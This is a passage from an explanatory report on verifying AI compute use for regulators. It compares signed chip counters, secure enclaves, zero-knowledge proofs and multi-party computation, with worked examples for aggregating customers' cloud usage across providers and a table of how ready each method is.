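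The H100 already has built-in keys and performance counters, but Ansari considers those counters a weak basis for enforcement because they were made for debugging and software can access them. He says secure counters still need research and development. He cites an estimate that such features would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that chips with them would take another four years to become widespread, for a total of about five and a half to eight years. Older chips would still lack these features.

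*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that a verifier hash and timestamp all the data entering and leaving a data center. The operator must later show that its declared jobs match the hashes. This method doesn't rely on the chips, but someone would still have to check the jobs confidentially. It also doesn't address hidden clusters.

### Computation in secure enclaves

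The protected areas of processors that hide a customer's work from its provider can also hide providers' records from a regulator. The procedure could work like this:

1. The regulator and the providers agree on a short program that adds up each customer's hours and lists only the customers above the threshold.
2. A protected area, or enclave, loads the program and produces a signed statement of exactly which program it is running.
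3. Each provider checks the statement and sends its records in encrypted form.
4. The enclave decrypts the records, adds them up and releases the list.

The regulator never sees the smaller customers' records, and the providers don't see each other's. An ordinary server could do the calculation in seconds, and cloud companies already sell this kind of protected computing.

Proving what happened in a training run is much harder. Ansari writes that existing protection for AI chips didn't yet work across several chips at once, but a leading run uses thousands.

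Everyone also has to trust the processor's manufacturer. Researchers have repeatedly broken into Intel's older enclaves, for example by observing indirect signals from the hardware or causing faults in it. *DICOMPUTE* (2026), a proposal for distributed AI computing, says that enclaves require trusted hardware and careful handling of indirect leaks. Enclaves also can't detect false records entered by a provider.

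### Zero-knowledge proofs

A provider can use a zero-knowledge proof to prove a statement about a number without revealing the number. For example, it could prove that a customer used no more than 50 million accelerator-hours in a year.

Each month, the provider publishes a "commitment" to the customer's hours, m. The commitment is the remainder when g^m × h^r is divided by a very large prime number, where g and h are public numbers and r is a secret random number. Nobody can work out m from the commitment. The provider also can't later claim a different m, as long as nobody knows which power of g gives h.

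When the regulator multiplies two commitments, the exponents add up:

(g^m1 × h^r1) × (g^m2 × h^r2) = g^(m1 + m2) × h^(r1 + r2)

The regulator multiplies the 12 monthly commitments to get a commitment to the year's total, without seeing any month's figure. The provider then has to prove that 50 million minus the total isn't negative. It commits separately to each binary digit of the difference and proves that each one is 0 or 1 without revealing which. Twenty-six digits are enough for any difference up to 67 million. If the customer had used more than 50 million hours, the difference would be negative and the provider couldn't write it in 26 binary digits.

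The same method can help find unreported use. A provider could prove that its customers' hours and idle time add up to the site's full 14.4 million hours a month, without revealing any customer's share. The provider could still cheat by recording a real customer's hours as idle, though a power meter might expose this.

Some cryptocurrencies already use similar proofs to hide the amounts of payments, so the mathematics is well tested. *A Privacy-Preserving Cloud Architecture for Distributed Machine Learning at Scale* (2025) reports that in a small experiment, adding zero-knowledge proofs and another privacy method increased response time from 102 to 134 milliseconds. This result has little bearing on usage reports, because they can take hours to prepare without causing any problem. However, Ansari cites earlier work that found zero-knowledge proofs too inefficient for proving every step of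 a large training run.

### Matching customers first

Several providers can add up a customer's total use only if they know they have the same customer. The customer might be "Northlight Research" at one provider, "NLR Asia" at another and a seemingly unrelated shell company at a third. Cryptography can't link these names unless the providers' records show that they belong to the same customer.

A practical solution is to give every large customer a number based on its ultimate owner. Providers would check ownership in the same way and on the same date, then add up use under that number. The date matters because ownership changes. According to The Business Times, Megaspeed listed the Malaysian company MSFusion as its wholly owned subsidiary in 2024, but by 2026 MSFusion's sole shareholder was a Cayman Islands company.

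Even correct ownership records can fail to show who uses the chips. The same article says that Megaspeed's parent company is Swiftdata and that a subsidiary of Alibaba lent Megaspeed money. A loan doesn't make the lender an owner, so if Speedmatrix did run chips for Alibaba, a search by owner would not have shown it. The providers therefore also need to record who uses the chips.

### Three providers and one customer

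Suppose the reporting threshold is 10^26 FLOP, and a customer used 4 × 10^25 FLOP at provider A, 3.5 × 10^25 at B and 3 × 10^25 at C. The total is 1.05 × 10^26, which is over the threshold even though no single provider's figure is. With multi-party computation, the providers can find this out without revealing their own figures to each other or the government.

A, B and C count in units of 10^24 FLOP, so their figures are 40, 35 and 30, and the threshold is 100. They keep only the last three digits of every sum. A splits its 40 into three pieces. It picks 612 and 275 at random, then chooses 153 so that the sum, 1,040, ends in 040. It keeps 612 and sends one of the other two pieces to B and the other to C. B and C do the same with their figures.

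| | Held by A | Held by B | Held by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces of A's 40 | 612 | 275 | 153 |
| Pieces of B's 35 | 108 | 844 | 83 |
| Pieces of C's 30 | 507 | 391 | 132 |
| Sum (last three digits) | 227 | 510 | 368 |

B sees only 275 from A, which could be part of any number. But the three sums in the bottom row add up to 1,105, whose last three digits are 105, the correct total.

The providers don't announce those sums, because everyone would then learn the total, and A could subtract its 40 to find that B and C had 65 together. Instead, they use a second procedure to compare the total with 100. It works out the total's binary digits while keeping each digit split into pieces, and the providers combine only the pieces of the final answer, "over". The government can then use its ordinary legal powers to ask about this customer.

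The answer still reveals a little, since A can tell from it that B and C together had more than 60. If officials could repeat the test with any threshold, they could find any whole number from 0 to 127 with seven yes-or-no answers. The law should therefore fix the threshold and how often the providers run the test.

A provider could also enter 20 instead of 40. To discourage this, the rules could require it to enter the figure from its hashed log, which an auditor might check later.

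Danish farmers used multi-party computation in 2008 to trade sugar-beet contracts without revealing their bids. *DICOMPUTE* notes that the method adds significant overhead to AI inference, which involves an enormous number of calculations. But using it to add three numbers and compare the total with 100 would take very little computing. Most of the work would probably be in matching customers, agreeing on the software and checking the inputs.

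### How ready is each method?

The table combines ratings from Avellar and Grunewald, Ansari, and Baker and colleagues with rough judgments about cost. Their ratings are based more on expert opinion than on tests. The entries for calculations on billing totals are also rough judgments, since no government has tried these methods on cloud usage reports.

| Method | Readiness | Cost | Main weaknesses |
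|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and import records | In use | Low | Forged papers; little information after resale |
| Power readings | Ready for rough checks | Low | Can't identify the number or type of chips |
| On-site inspections | In use | High | Fake equipment; don't show remote users |
| Audits of cloud use | Possible within about a year | Medium | Depend on providers' records |
| Whistleblower programs | Ready | Low | Unpredictable |
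| Signed chip counters | Five and a half to eight years from wide use | High | Tampering; older chips |
| Enclaves for billing totals | Technology on sale | Low | Hardware flaws; false inputs |
| Enclaves for large training runs | Need research | High | Must work securely across thousands of chips |
| Zero-knowledge proofs for totals | In use in other fields | Low | False inputs |
| Zero-knowledge proofs for large training runs | Impractical | Very high | Far too much computation |
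| Multi-party computation for totals | In use in other fields | Low to medium | Wrongly matched customers; false inputs |

For billing totals, a government could start with a trial in which three providers use invented customers, some split across companies with different names. The trial would show how often the providers match customers correctly before any real data are at risk.

Signed counters need more caution, partly because they are years away. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists the verification of computing workloads as an unsolved problem and warns that hardware monitoring could lead to unreasonable surveillance of people who use chips legitimately. A counter that works in a data center would also work in a home computer, so a law requiring counters should apply only to data-center chips.
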